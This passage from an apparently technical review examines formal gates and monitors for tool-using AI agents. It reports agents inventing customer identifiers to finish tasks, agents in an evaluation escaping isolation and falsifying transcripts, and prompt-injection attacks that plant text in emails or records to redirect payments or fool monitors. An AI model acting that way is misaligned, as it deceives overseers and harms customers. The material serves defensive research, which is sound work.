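Model size alone does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models and reached safe success rates of about 40% with Agent-C. Other differences between the models may matter, and so may the simulated customer, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Kamath and colleagues' experiments and a seven-billion-parameter model in Sah and colleagues'.

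Both systems let the model try again, so regeneration explains little of the difference between them. Compared with prompting the model again, Agent-C's finer-grained method added 5.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on retail tasks and 2.5 on airline tasks.

Sah and colleagues' system also has a loophole. After three rejections in one turn, the system runs the last proposal anyway, so it is not strictly a gate. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and counting those 28 as failures changed the outcome of just one.

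The type of verifier matters more for safety. Agent-C's solver applies fixed rules to the whole recorded trace, whereas Sah and colleagues' verifier is a prompted language model that judges one turn at a time and keeps no lasting record of the safety state. At its best, the language-model verifier misses about 6% of violations. If each run contained ten forbidden proposals and the misses were independent, at least one would get through in about 46% of runs.

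The largest difference is probably in the rules. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the retail tasks on its own, but the audit counted none of these runs as safe. The audit found invented identifiers in 94% of the model's retail runs across all versions. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The benchmark's database accepted the lookup, and the agent completed the task without identifying the actual customer.

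The verifier's prompt requires it to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, because the agent needs them for authentication. This made it hard for the verifier to block calls to these tools with invented arguments, which the audit counted as violations.

Agent-C's authentication rule might not have stopped it either. The rule accepts any email address, or any name and postcode, as long as the lookup returns the order's owner. A lucky guess would therefore comply with Agent-C's rule but fail the audit by Sah and colleagues. Neither study ran the other's gate or audit, so exactly how much each difference contributed is unknown.

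Sah and colleagues propose "strict grounding gates", which would reject any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. For a customer's first lookup, the gate would also have to accept details from the customer's messages. This rule concerns provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data. A later section discusses whether such records can be trusted.

They also emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection. Counting unsafe successes, the success rate was 18.7% in runs where the verifier rejected something but no tool reported an error, and 21.3% in runs without any rejections or errors. Success was thus only slightly lower in the runs with rejections, and most runs failed even when the verifier approved every call.

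### Safety without completion

As with the refund gate, the rule "no order details before authentication" holds whatever the model proposes, because the gate can block every call that would break it. But the gate cannot make the model propose the calls needed to complete a task. If the model keeps proposing the same forbidden refund, the gate blocks it each time, and the customer never gets a permitted refund. To guarantee completion, the designer would need the environment assumption that the model eventually proposes each call the task needs, in an order the rules allow.

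Allowing more attempts helps only if the model changes its proposals. In the 28 runs where Sah and colleagues' verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time. They conclude that the model was stuck in a loop and that raising the limit to five or ten attempts would have made almost no difference. If each new attempt instead had an independent 20% chance of being compliant, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89%.

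In some tasks, refusing the request is the correct outcome. In one test case, a customer wanted a full refund for a basic-economy ticket booked more than 24 hours earlier, which the airline's policy forbids. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human, which counts as a success on the benchmark. A gate can support such outcomes by always permitting a transfer to a human, though the model still has to propose the transfer.

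Blocking a call in the middle of a procedure can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a transaction with several steps may leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent could cancel a customer's old flight before the gate blocks the payment for the new one. Every call that ran obeyed the rules, but the customer has no flight. The airline could prevent this by giving the agent a single tool that makes both changes or neither. Otherwise, the gate would have to check before the cancellation that the later steps can still succeed, which requires assumptions about seats, prices and the payment system.

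### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of AWS Greenlight, a commercial gate. Greenlight denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations by default, and a company's staff decide which connections to allow, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A language model drafts further rules from material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Staff review these rules before they take effect.

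Greenlight uses automated reasoning (proof by mathematical logic) at two stages. Before deployment, it looks for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Staff can also see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. During operation, Greenlight checks each tool call and blocks those that violate the approved rules.

The rules run outside the agent, either in a gateway in front of the tools or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that isolates the agent. ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* explains that an agent could ignore rules inside its own reasoning loop to finish a task. Denying access by default also blocks routes that nobody thought of, so the agent cannot bypass the rules to reach a payment system.

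AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at the launch that agents using the service never break their specified rules, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Shawn Bice, a vice president at AWS, claimed more narrowly that the method should make it possible to check all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model, according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*. If this model omits a side effect of a permitted tool, the proof does not cover it.

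Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step gives an agent a success rate of only about 35% over 1,000 steps. The calculation is the same as for the taxiway monitor (the exact figure is 37%) and assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. But this success rate measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly, and a gate stops only the errors that break a rule. If an agent books a permitted flight on the wrong day, the gate lets the call through. If the gate blocks a call, the task remains unfinished until the agent finds another way.

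In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), AWS says that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". A proof about rules is not enough to establish this. A company considering the service would also need to measure the safe success rate on its own tasks.

The preview does not yet support multi-agent systems, although AWS plans to add this. Rules about the sequence of calls are harder to enforce in such systems. If one agent authenticates a customer and another reads the customer's order, a gate that records only the second agent's calls will block a legitimate request. The gates would need a shared history that also records which customer each call concerns, so that authenticating one customer does not allow access to another's order.

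## Writing and checking the specification

A gate enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Suppose the shop's policy reads "refunds above $100 need a manager's approval", and an engineer formalizes it as

□((run ∧ amount > 100) → approved)

The formula obeys the grammar of the logic, and a gate that checks the amount before each payment provably satisfies it. But if a customer returns a $180 coat and the agent proposes two refunds of $90, the gate allows both without a manager seeing either. Whoever wrote the policy almost certainly meant the total for the order. The proof is correct, but the shop now wrongly believes that a manager approves every large refund. A better solver would not help, because the error is in the formula.

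Software can check whether a formula is well-formed, meaning that it obeys the grammar. A formula is semantically correct if it allows exactly the traces that the policy's authors would allow, and a program can check this only if someone has already written a correct formula to compare it with.

### How accurately language models translate

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into the formal language PDDL. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced well-formed output for 96.1% of problems but semantically correct output for only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Several studies found that more than 90% of temporal-logic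 formulas were well-formed.

The review grades its own evidence with an adapted version of GRADE, a scheme from medicine. The planning figures get the lowest grade, Very Low, as do six of the other eight main claims. The planning figures are graded so low partly because they come from a single benchmark. The figure for well-formed temporal logic gets Moderate. When the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found ten apparently eligible studies that the first search had missed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a planning problem is a different kind of text from a rule, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models do with policies.

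Newer models do much better on temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from seven software documents five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was correct 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%.

The models did worst on two rules about permission. One requirement allows a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. Another lets the person who started a call talk while everyone else may only listen, and 27% of its translations were correct. The typical mistake in the first case could also occur with the policy "refunds are allowed except while a fraud check is open". A plausible translation is □((req ∧ ¬check) → ○run), where the signal check is on during a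 fraud check. While a check is open, the condition of this formula is false, so the formula permits anything, including a refund. The shop needs □(check → ¬run). Company policies consist largely of permissions and exceptions, so the averages over all 15 requirements probably overstate how well these models would translate them.

Language models also translate long requirements into formulas less consistently than short ones. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators (two language models, each at two randomness settings) on robot instructions from a standard benchmark, which average nine words, and on sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. All four generators produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25.0% of the legal sections. If each legal section has one intended meaning, at least one of the four formulas was wrong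 for 75% of the sections.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A single model call turned the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 16 rules that gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. But such tests cover only situations their author thought of, and an engineer who forgets split refunds when writing the rule will probably forget them when writing the tests.

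### Circuits and company policies

The reasoning models that write circuits can also start from ordinary language. *Natural Synthesis* tested this with plain-language descriptions of 57 circuits that already had formal specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 38 correct circuits from the original formal specifications, about 32 directly from the descriptions, and 30 when it first wrote its own formal specification from the description.

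The model's specifications were less reliable than its circuits. On average over three runs, a checker proved 9.3 of the 57 specifications equivalent to the originals and 8.7 different. A further 12.7 were still malformed after three attempts, and the comparison timed out for the other 26.3. Some of the specifications proved different may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

On average, 33.7 circuits passed a check against the model's own specification, but only 25.7 of these also passed against the human specification. About a quarter of the circuits with a proof therefore had no proof of what the human had specified. This share comes close to measuring false assurance, although in some cases the second check may have run out of time.

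Company policies are probably harder to translate than these descriptions. The description of the detector for finished clients, for example, names the input and output, gives their sizes and states when the output must be on. The signals are all Boolean, and nothing outside them matters. The description was also written from the formula, so it covers what the formula covers.

A company policy doesn't list the signals that a formal specification needs. Someone has to decide which tool argument or database field stands for "the customer confirmed", and the policy text may not settle every case. The retail policy in τ-bench lets customers exchange an item for one "of the same product but of different product option". Read literally, this forbids replacing a broken chair with an identical one. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses this gap as a test case, and also reports that audits of τ-bench found reference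 answers that contradict the policy documents.

### Rules from hazard analysis

Even a perfect translation leaves out any harm that the policy's authors overlooked. Hazard analysis starts from the harms instead of the text, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes it as a source of rules for agents. A widely used method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it, analysts go from losses to the hazards that could cause them, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to a constraint that excludes each unsafe action. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the refund gate, they could lead to these rules:

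| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | A verified customer's request gets no answer | Every request leads to run or deny |
| It causes harm | The gate pays the second half of a split refund | Approval depends on the total paid per order |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The gate pays before verification | No run before ver |
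| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A morning's verification still counts when someone else uses the computer that evening | Verification expires after a set time |

Analysts can find the split refund in the second row by asking when a payment does harm, regardless of how the policy is worded. But the examples come from their knowledge of the business, so nothing proves that the list is complete.

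Someone then has to turn the listed requirements into enforceable rules without omitting any. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two obligations, coverage (every relevant requirement has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule has a requirement that justifies it). Its pipeline numbers the requirements and links them to rules in both directions, which exposes missing links.

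An agent can score perfectly on a specification that covers too little of the intended policy. Hong and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and STPA to write an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records, then coded 23 of the rules by hand. With these guardrails, no run broke any of the 23. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automatically translated the same policy into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and added some constraints from the tools' code. When 300 of the runs with Hong's guardrails were replayed, the broader rules blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 that tried to write to a record.

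The perfect score covered only about a quarter of the policy. Rules that block almost every write may also be too strict for the agent to do its job. Mondl and colleagues measured how much the rules covered but did not test whether agents could still finish their tasks.

### Rules learned from traces

Sometimes a system has logs but no written rules. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes good and bad traces and searches for a simple GR(1) specification that separates them. Every good trace must satisfy the implication from assumptions to guarantees, while every bad trace must satisfy the assumptions and break a guarantee.

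For each test specification, the team generated 20 good and 20 bad traces. The tool found a separating specification within three minutes for all 60 benchmarks in GR(1) form and for 38 of the 60 that were not. A case counts as solved if the result separates the 40 traces, even if it differs from the original specification, and many formulas can separate the same traces. In an example from the paper, a developer wants □(a → ◇b), but a general-purpose learner returns a ∨ ¬b, which constrains only the first step.

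A learned assumption is weaker evidence about the environment than it may seem, because it can be false in some of the traces it was learned from. A good trace that violates the assumption still satisfies the implication. The assumption has to hold only in the bad traces, so that the failure there counts as the component's.

Suppose the shop learns the assumption "the identity service answers within 30 steps" and then finds no violations in 1,000 new sessions. If future sessions are independent and resemble these, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of them will break the assumption. It cannot use the logs to derive such a bound for a new version of the service or for an attacker who first appears next month.

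Even the logged sessions are inconclusive for assumptions that use "eventually" or "again and again". The learner represents each infinite trace as a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, and no real log can show that a loop will keep repeating.

### Contradictions and dead conditions

Some errors are detectable without knowing what the policy means. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a 26-billion-parameter model translate the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into candidate rules, each of which attaches a condition from a fixed list to certain tools. An ordinary program then compared the candidates with the tools' descriptions. It found defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%):

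| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no available tool can do | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

In one retail candidate, the model applied "authenticate the user" to every tool, including the two lookups that perform authentication. This rule would have made authentication impossible, so the program exempted the lookups. Larger models make such mistakes too. A frontier model wrote a rule requiring authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

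After some rules were repaired, others rejected and duplicates merged, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. A gate with these rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a separate reference version of the policy. That share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail, so an imperfect translation can still prevent most violations.

The program checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it misses pairs of rules that each block the tool the other requires first. Finding such pairs requires a search over sequences of calls, as in model checking or a realizability test. Environment assumptions also need the well-separation check.

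A rule can also fail by never applying, because □(p → q) holds trivially if p never occurs (vacuous satisfaction). A model checker can detect this by searching for a trace in which p occurs. If there is none, either the rule is unnecessary or its condition is wrong.

In tests where planted text tries to hijack an agent, Yu and colleagues found a rule that failed to block some of the calls it was meant to stop. The rule, which was against unknown recipients, checked an argument called "recipient". Some tools use a different name for that argument, so for them the condition was always false and the gate let the calls through. With a workplace-chat agent, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases under the original rule and in none after an automatic repair. But the repair replaced the rule with a broader one, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

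### Finding gaps with a solver

Two conditions can each be sensible and still leave a gap between them. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which engineers write conditions for accepting requests. In one example, an engineer assumes that every network request uses either a low or a high port number:

request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

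The symbol || means "or". To check that the condition always holds, a solver searches for a value that makes it false, here an integer from 81 to 1024. The verifier uses Z3, the same solver as Agent-C, and returns 81. Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all have passed, although 944 port numbers make the condition false.

The refund policy would have a similar gap if one rule paid refunds below $100 automatically and another sent refunds above $100 to a manager, because neither would cover a refund of exactly $100. Checking the condition "amount < 100 || amount > 100" would return 100 as the counterexample. Someone at the shop would then have to decide how to handle that amount. The check cannot reveal the split refund, because the condition includes only one amount and no refund history.

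The verifier can also compare two versions of a rule. Google's example allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. A rewritten version omits a pair of brackets, and the verifier shows that it also allows port 443 outside production. A third kind of check tests whether an assertion holds under given assumptions. In the example, the assumptions are that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a counterexample, a privileged production request that the policy accepts.

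The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a function it has no model of. Google presents this as a way to avoid false alarms, but a team that treats an inconclusive result as a pass may deploy a faulty rule.

### Scenarios for people to judge

Someone who knows the business has to check the formula against its purpose. Few such people read temporal logic, but they can judge concrete scenarios. Saha and colleagues' method generates these by translating several candidate formulas into automata and computing traces on which the candidates disagree. In their system, language models label whether each trace fits the text, and the generators use these labels to revise their formulas. On short instructions with one clear reading, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.4%.

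For the refund policy, one candidate might limit each refund and another might limit the total per order. A trace with two $90 refunds on one order and no approval would separate them, and a manager could immediately say whether it is acceptable. If no candidate mentions the total, no such trace appears. Saha and colleagues' system accepts a formula when all generators agree on it, even though they may share a mistake.

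They also had people judge formulas for the driving law. For each of 106 formulas, raters saw one of the shortest traces that violate it and decided whether the trace also violates the law. In 89 cases (84%), the majority said yes. A correct formula must pass this test, but the test mainly detects formulas that forbid too much. The flawed refund formula would pass, because its shortest violation is a single refund above $100 without approval, which the shop does want to forbid. Raters would also need to see traces that the formula allows.

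Recorded sessions are another source of scenarios. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over earlier runs of the agent, recorded without a gate, and count how many calls in successful runs each rule would have refused. In a telecom policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls.

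*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* instead compares its rules' verdicts on recorded runs with those of a judge, a language model that has read the policy. This can expose rules that are too weak or too strict, but it cannot expose a misreading that the judge and the translator share. Replay on successful runs would not expose the split-refund error either, because that rule is too weak. To find it, the shop would have to ask a manager which of the payments that the gate allowed should have needed approval.

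## Which assumptions hold for open-ended users and tools

Suppose the shop has corrected its refund policy, so that a manager must approve any payment that takes an order's refunds above $100 in total. The gate provably enforces this rule. The shop can still lose money if the gate receives false signals or if the agent can pay by another route, and the proof covers neither case. It rests on assumptions about customers, tools and text, which the shop can treat in four ways:

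- It can enforce an assumption by design, so that nothing in the system is able to break it.
- It can check an assumption at run time and respond when it fails.
- It can estimate how often an assumption fails, without knowing which cases are the failures.
- It can choose guarantees that do not rely on the assumption.

| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | How it fails | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
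| Every action passes the gate | Every safety rule | The agent reaches the payment system by another route | Enforce by design |
| The execution environment is isolated | Every safety rule, and the gate's own records | The agent gets out of its sandbox | Enforce by design, but keep payment keys elsewhere |
| Other agents do not interfere | Rules that compare a call with stored data | Another agent changes the data after the check, or passes on planted text | Enforce by design for data; do not rely on it for messages |
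| The recorded history is true | Rules about earlier events, such as "no refund before verification" | Planted text enters the record as fact | Enforce by design, by recording where each fact came from |
| Tools answer in time | Progress rules | A service is slow, down or discontinued | Check at run time, with a deadline |
| Tool results are accurate | "Refunds go to the customers entitled to them" | A record is wrong or out of date | Estimate |
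| Tools and their descriptions do not change unnoticed | Every rule that names a tool or a signal | The operator changes what a tool does and keeps its name | Check at run time |
| Users are who they claim to be | "No refund goes to an impostor" | Someone uses stolen credentials | Estimate |
| Users reply | "Every request leads to a payment" | The customer leaves | Do not rely on it |
| Retrieved text carries no instructions to the model | Any guarantee that depends on the model choosing the right action | Someone plants instructions in an email, web page or database | Do not rely on it |

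### Routes around the gate

The proof of the safety rule covers only what the gate sends, so the rule protects the shop only if every payment goes through the gate. This condition is called complete mediation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lists it as one of seven deployment assumptions for a set of theorems about agents that read untrusted text. In Dongol's version, the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time. An agent with an unmonitored web browser breaks this assumption.

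To enforce the $100 limit, the gate has to decide one request at a time and update the total before it checks the next. If the agent proposes two $90 refunds in parallel and the gate compares each with the total paid so far, both pass.

Designers can easily overestimate how complete their mediation is. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system whose kernel checks agents' actions, including calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and outside tools. The first version of the paper claimed that the kernel mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. The author withdrew the claim after counting the paths with a test program, which found 59, 43 of them mediated. The kernel mediated every tool call, but six paths through the lower-level system-call interface had no gate.

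A gate in front of the tools also misses actions that the agent does not declare, as *Kairos* (2026) points out. If a permitted tool runs scripts, the gate receives the call "run this script" but not the web requests the script makes. *Kairos* instead places its monitor on the host computer, where all input and output passes through it. This covers undeclared actions, but whether an action is authorized often depends on where its data came from, which a monitor at this level can only approximate. *Kairos* therefore postpones some decisions. It can apply a file change to a copy visible only to the agent, let the agent continue, and discard the copy if it refuses the change. It can't postpone the decision on a request whose answer the agent needs, so it must decide before sending the request.

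The shop's problem is simpler because only payments matter. If the payment system accepts only instructions signed with a key that the gate holds, an undeclared web request cannot trigger a payment. The shop then only has to protect that key, rather than list every path out of the agent's sandbox.

The key should be outside the sandbox, because sandboxes also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated, and roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified passages. The assumptions of isolation, a true history and no interference between agents therefore failed in the same incident. A risk estimate that treats these failures as independent and multiplies three small probabilities would be far too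 low.

Agents can also interfere with each other in ordinary operation. Locking the data, as with Agent-C, prevents some of this, but messages between agents are harder to control. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which text planted in a database passes from one agent to another. If the agent that reads the database sends on a summary, the receiving agent may treat it as a request from a trusted agent. Either the system has to send the text's origin with the message, or the receiving agent has to treat every message as untrusted.

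### Whether the recorded history is true

The refund gate's memory of ver is a very short history. A rule such as "pay only a payee the customer has paid before" needs a longer history, and its verdicts are only as reliable as the record of that history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules by replaying recorded agent runs through a temporal-logic monitor. The logic can refer to data such as payees and limit how long ago an event may have happened.

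Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers try to hijack it with planted text. The main analysis used runs of GPT-4o without any defence. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680 runs that included one. Another 123 runs were benign.

Kekatos and colleagues first wrote five general rules. Each requires approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. They then wrote two narrower rules. One flags a payment unless the payee appeared in earlier account records, and the other flags an email unless the recipient appeared in a directory.

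| Rule | Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five general rules | All | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| General rule on payments | Banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee must be in account records | Banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| General rule on sending data | Office | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Recipient must be in the directory | Office | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and has no further turn, so nobody can approve a proposed action. The condition "approved earlier" in the general rules was therefore never true, and each rule flagged every action of its type, regardless of the history. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. This explains the many false alarms, since the rules flagged paying a bill as well as paying an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues consider these rules suitable for selecting runs for human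 review, but too imprecise for blocking actions.

The rule about payees does use the history. In both runs of one banking pair, the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and then sends money. In the benign run, it pays a supplier whose account number is in the transactions, while in the attacked run it pays a number that appears only in an email. A rule about where the number came from can distinguish the two runs, which no rule about the last call alone can do.

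However, an attacker can write into the history that this rule reads, and the monitor does not check whether text that looks like a record really is one. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line of false content to each run that the provenance rules had flagged, the verdict changed to "known" in up to 94% of the 403 banking runs and 99% of the 203 office runs.

After the repair, a payee counts as known only if the agent called a lookup tool and that call's result included the payee. With this change, the false content altered none of the verdicts. The rules flagged the same number of successful attacks and the same number of benign runs as before.

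The original and repaired rules performed identically on runs without false content, so a team that tests its gate only on ordinary sessions cannot tell which kind of provenance check it has.

The repair works only if the lookup tool returns the stored data faithfully and an attacker cannot forge a matching call. Outsiders must also be unable to write the data that the lookup returns. Dongol calls this assumption "trusted channels" and gives a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders as an example of an untrusted source. In the shop's database, the shop records who owns an order, but the customer types the delivery note. A genuine lookup returns both, so the gate needs a record of where each field came from.

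Text can also outlast the session in which the agent read it. Dongol's theorems assume that a new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content, and an agent with long-term memory breaks this assumption.

The replay study used small benign samples (25 banking runs and 46 office runs), and its monitor stopped no live agent, so how agents would have reacted to a block is unknown. A general rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, which would have left time to intervene, but no rule fired in 29.9% of them.

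Kekatos and colleagues also list twelve fields that a log should contain for such rules. The three attack benchmarks they examined lack several of them, including timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the state before and after each call, and the source's trust level. A shop can record all of these when the agent calls a tool, but it can't reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

### Tools that fail, err or change

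A refund gate can handle a slow tool with a deadline, as an earlier section showed. The shop should also expect some public tools to fail permanently. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked remote MCP servers for twelve weeks, and the share still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The assumption "the tool eventually answers" is false for a service that has closed. The shop can get a firmer commitment from a supplier under contract, but the gate still needs its deadline in case the supplier fails.

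A gate can check the form of a tool's result, but usually not its truth. The message "verified: customer 4711" may be well-formed but wrong. The shop can compare the result with a second source or have staff check a random sample. The sample gives an error rate for ordinary cases, but that rate does not show which of today's results are wrong. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions with a formally verified core, accordingly lists the behaviour of outside tools among its trust assumptions.

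Even an accurate tool may change later. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. The registry stores each server's name, description, software packages and network address, but not its tool definitions, so a client cannot use it to detect that a tool has changed. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. Of the same 8,900 servers, 370 (4.2%) had kept their name but moved their network address to a different host.

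A developer may move a server or rewrite its description for good reasons, so these figures do not measure attacks. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's security scan, but only 56% of the findings in a hand-checked sample were real. Even a well-intentioned change can break a guarantee for the shop. Suppose the identity service used to send ver after checking a document and now sends it after checking an email address. The gate's formula, proof and input are unchanged, but ver no longer means that a document was checked.

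Kraishan recommends pinning, in which the client stores the version it has reviewed. If the client also stores the tool definitions, it can refuse to use a tool whose definition has changed until someone has reviewed it. This does not detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed requests to 16 real MCP servers and found that their recorded versions were the same both times. Ten servers responded consistently in all three passes. The paper concludes that pinning a version does not fix a tool's behaviour, and proposes checking the behaviour when the agent uses the tool. Such a check has to allow for normal variation, because a weather server gave different answers for a legitimate reason.

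The shop could test its identity service in this way by regularly submitting a fictitious customer who should fail. If the service returns ver, the gate should stop paying until someone investigates. A malicious service might detect the test, but the test would probably reveal an accidental change.

### Users who lie, leave or approve too quickly

The identity service can establish only that someone has the right password, phone or document. The shop can estimate how often such people are impostors from customers' complaints about refunds they never requested. The estimate will be too low if some victims do not notice, and it can become outdated as soon as an attacker finds a weakness in the service.

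The gate's deadline also covers customers who fail to reply. But some rules need a reply from someone the shop trusts, such as the manager who approves large refunds. Dongol compares two kinds of approval in an example where an agent sends email replies that its user, Alice, has approved. If her approval permits the next email whatever its content, an instruction planted in an incoming email can make the agent use that approval to send out private data. The monitor then blocks the reply Alice approved, because her approval has already been used. If she approves the exact text, only that text can go out. An attacker who can time the replies exactly may still learn whether the private data equals the approved text, but this is a far smaller leak. The shop's manager should likewise approve a particular amount, payee and order, and each approval should be valid for one payment.

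A gate can enforce all of this even if the manager made the wrong decision. *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but not whether the reviewer should have given it. Reviewers' judgement may get worse as the number of requests grows. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

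One remedy is to ask the user less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks. The agent has to ask ten times if the user approves each action separately, but only once if the user reads the email and endorses it as trustworthy. More then depends on that one answer, because a user who overlooks a harmful item has endorsed it too.

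The replay study also measured how often users gave explicit permission before the agent changed data. They did so in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies tell the agent to get confirmation first, but in only 0.6% of a set of 483 attacks that spread harm over several harmless-looking calls. A rule that requires approval can work only if the agent has to stop and ask and the user can then reply.

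### Text that cannot choose actions

It is unsafe to assume that retrieved text is harmless after filtering, because testing a filter on known attacks cannot show that it will stop every attack. A system can instead limit what the text can influence.

The simplest way is to remove tools. In Dongol's "fence", as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that planted instructions could misuse. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The fenced agent is relatively secure, meaning that an attacker can distinguish two values of the user's data only if the reference agent would also let an attacker distinguish them. The theorem holds for any plan, provided that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that the times at which the model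 follows planted instructions do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

The fence has to come early. If the agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, it can follow an instruction planted in the email before the fence takes effect. An early fence would be useless for a refund agent, because reading the customer's message would remove its ability to propose refunds. The theorem also covers only data leaks, so it doesn't apply to an agent that pays the wrong person without revealing anything.

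CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the tools but separates control from untrusted data. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built their model checker on top of it, describe two language models with different roles:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as restricted Python code. It never reads untrusted text.
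2. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an order number. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores the extracted values in variables.

If the plan is "find the order number in this email and look up the order", an instruction in the email can change the number but cannot add a payment to the plan. This holds without any assumption about the email.

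Separation does not protect the data that a correctly chosen action uses, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that planted text can still manipulate it. If the plan is "pay the account named in this email", the attacker only needs to change the account. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels, for example to ensure that a new password came from the user.

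Some labels are unknown when the model writes the plan. For example, a calendar event's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the agent may not learn who wrote it until it opens the event. The check that Nikolaou and colleagues run before execution treats every value of unknown origin as untrusted. It can express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies they considered, and it leaves policies that depend on run-time information to the interpreter.

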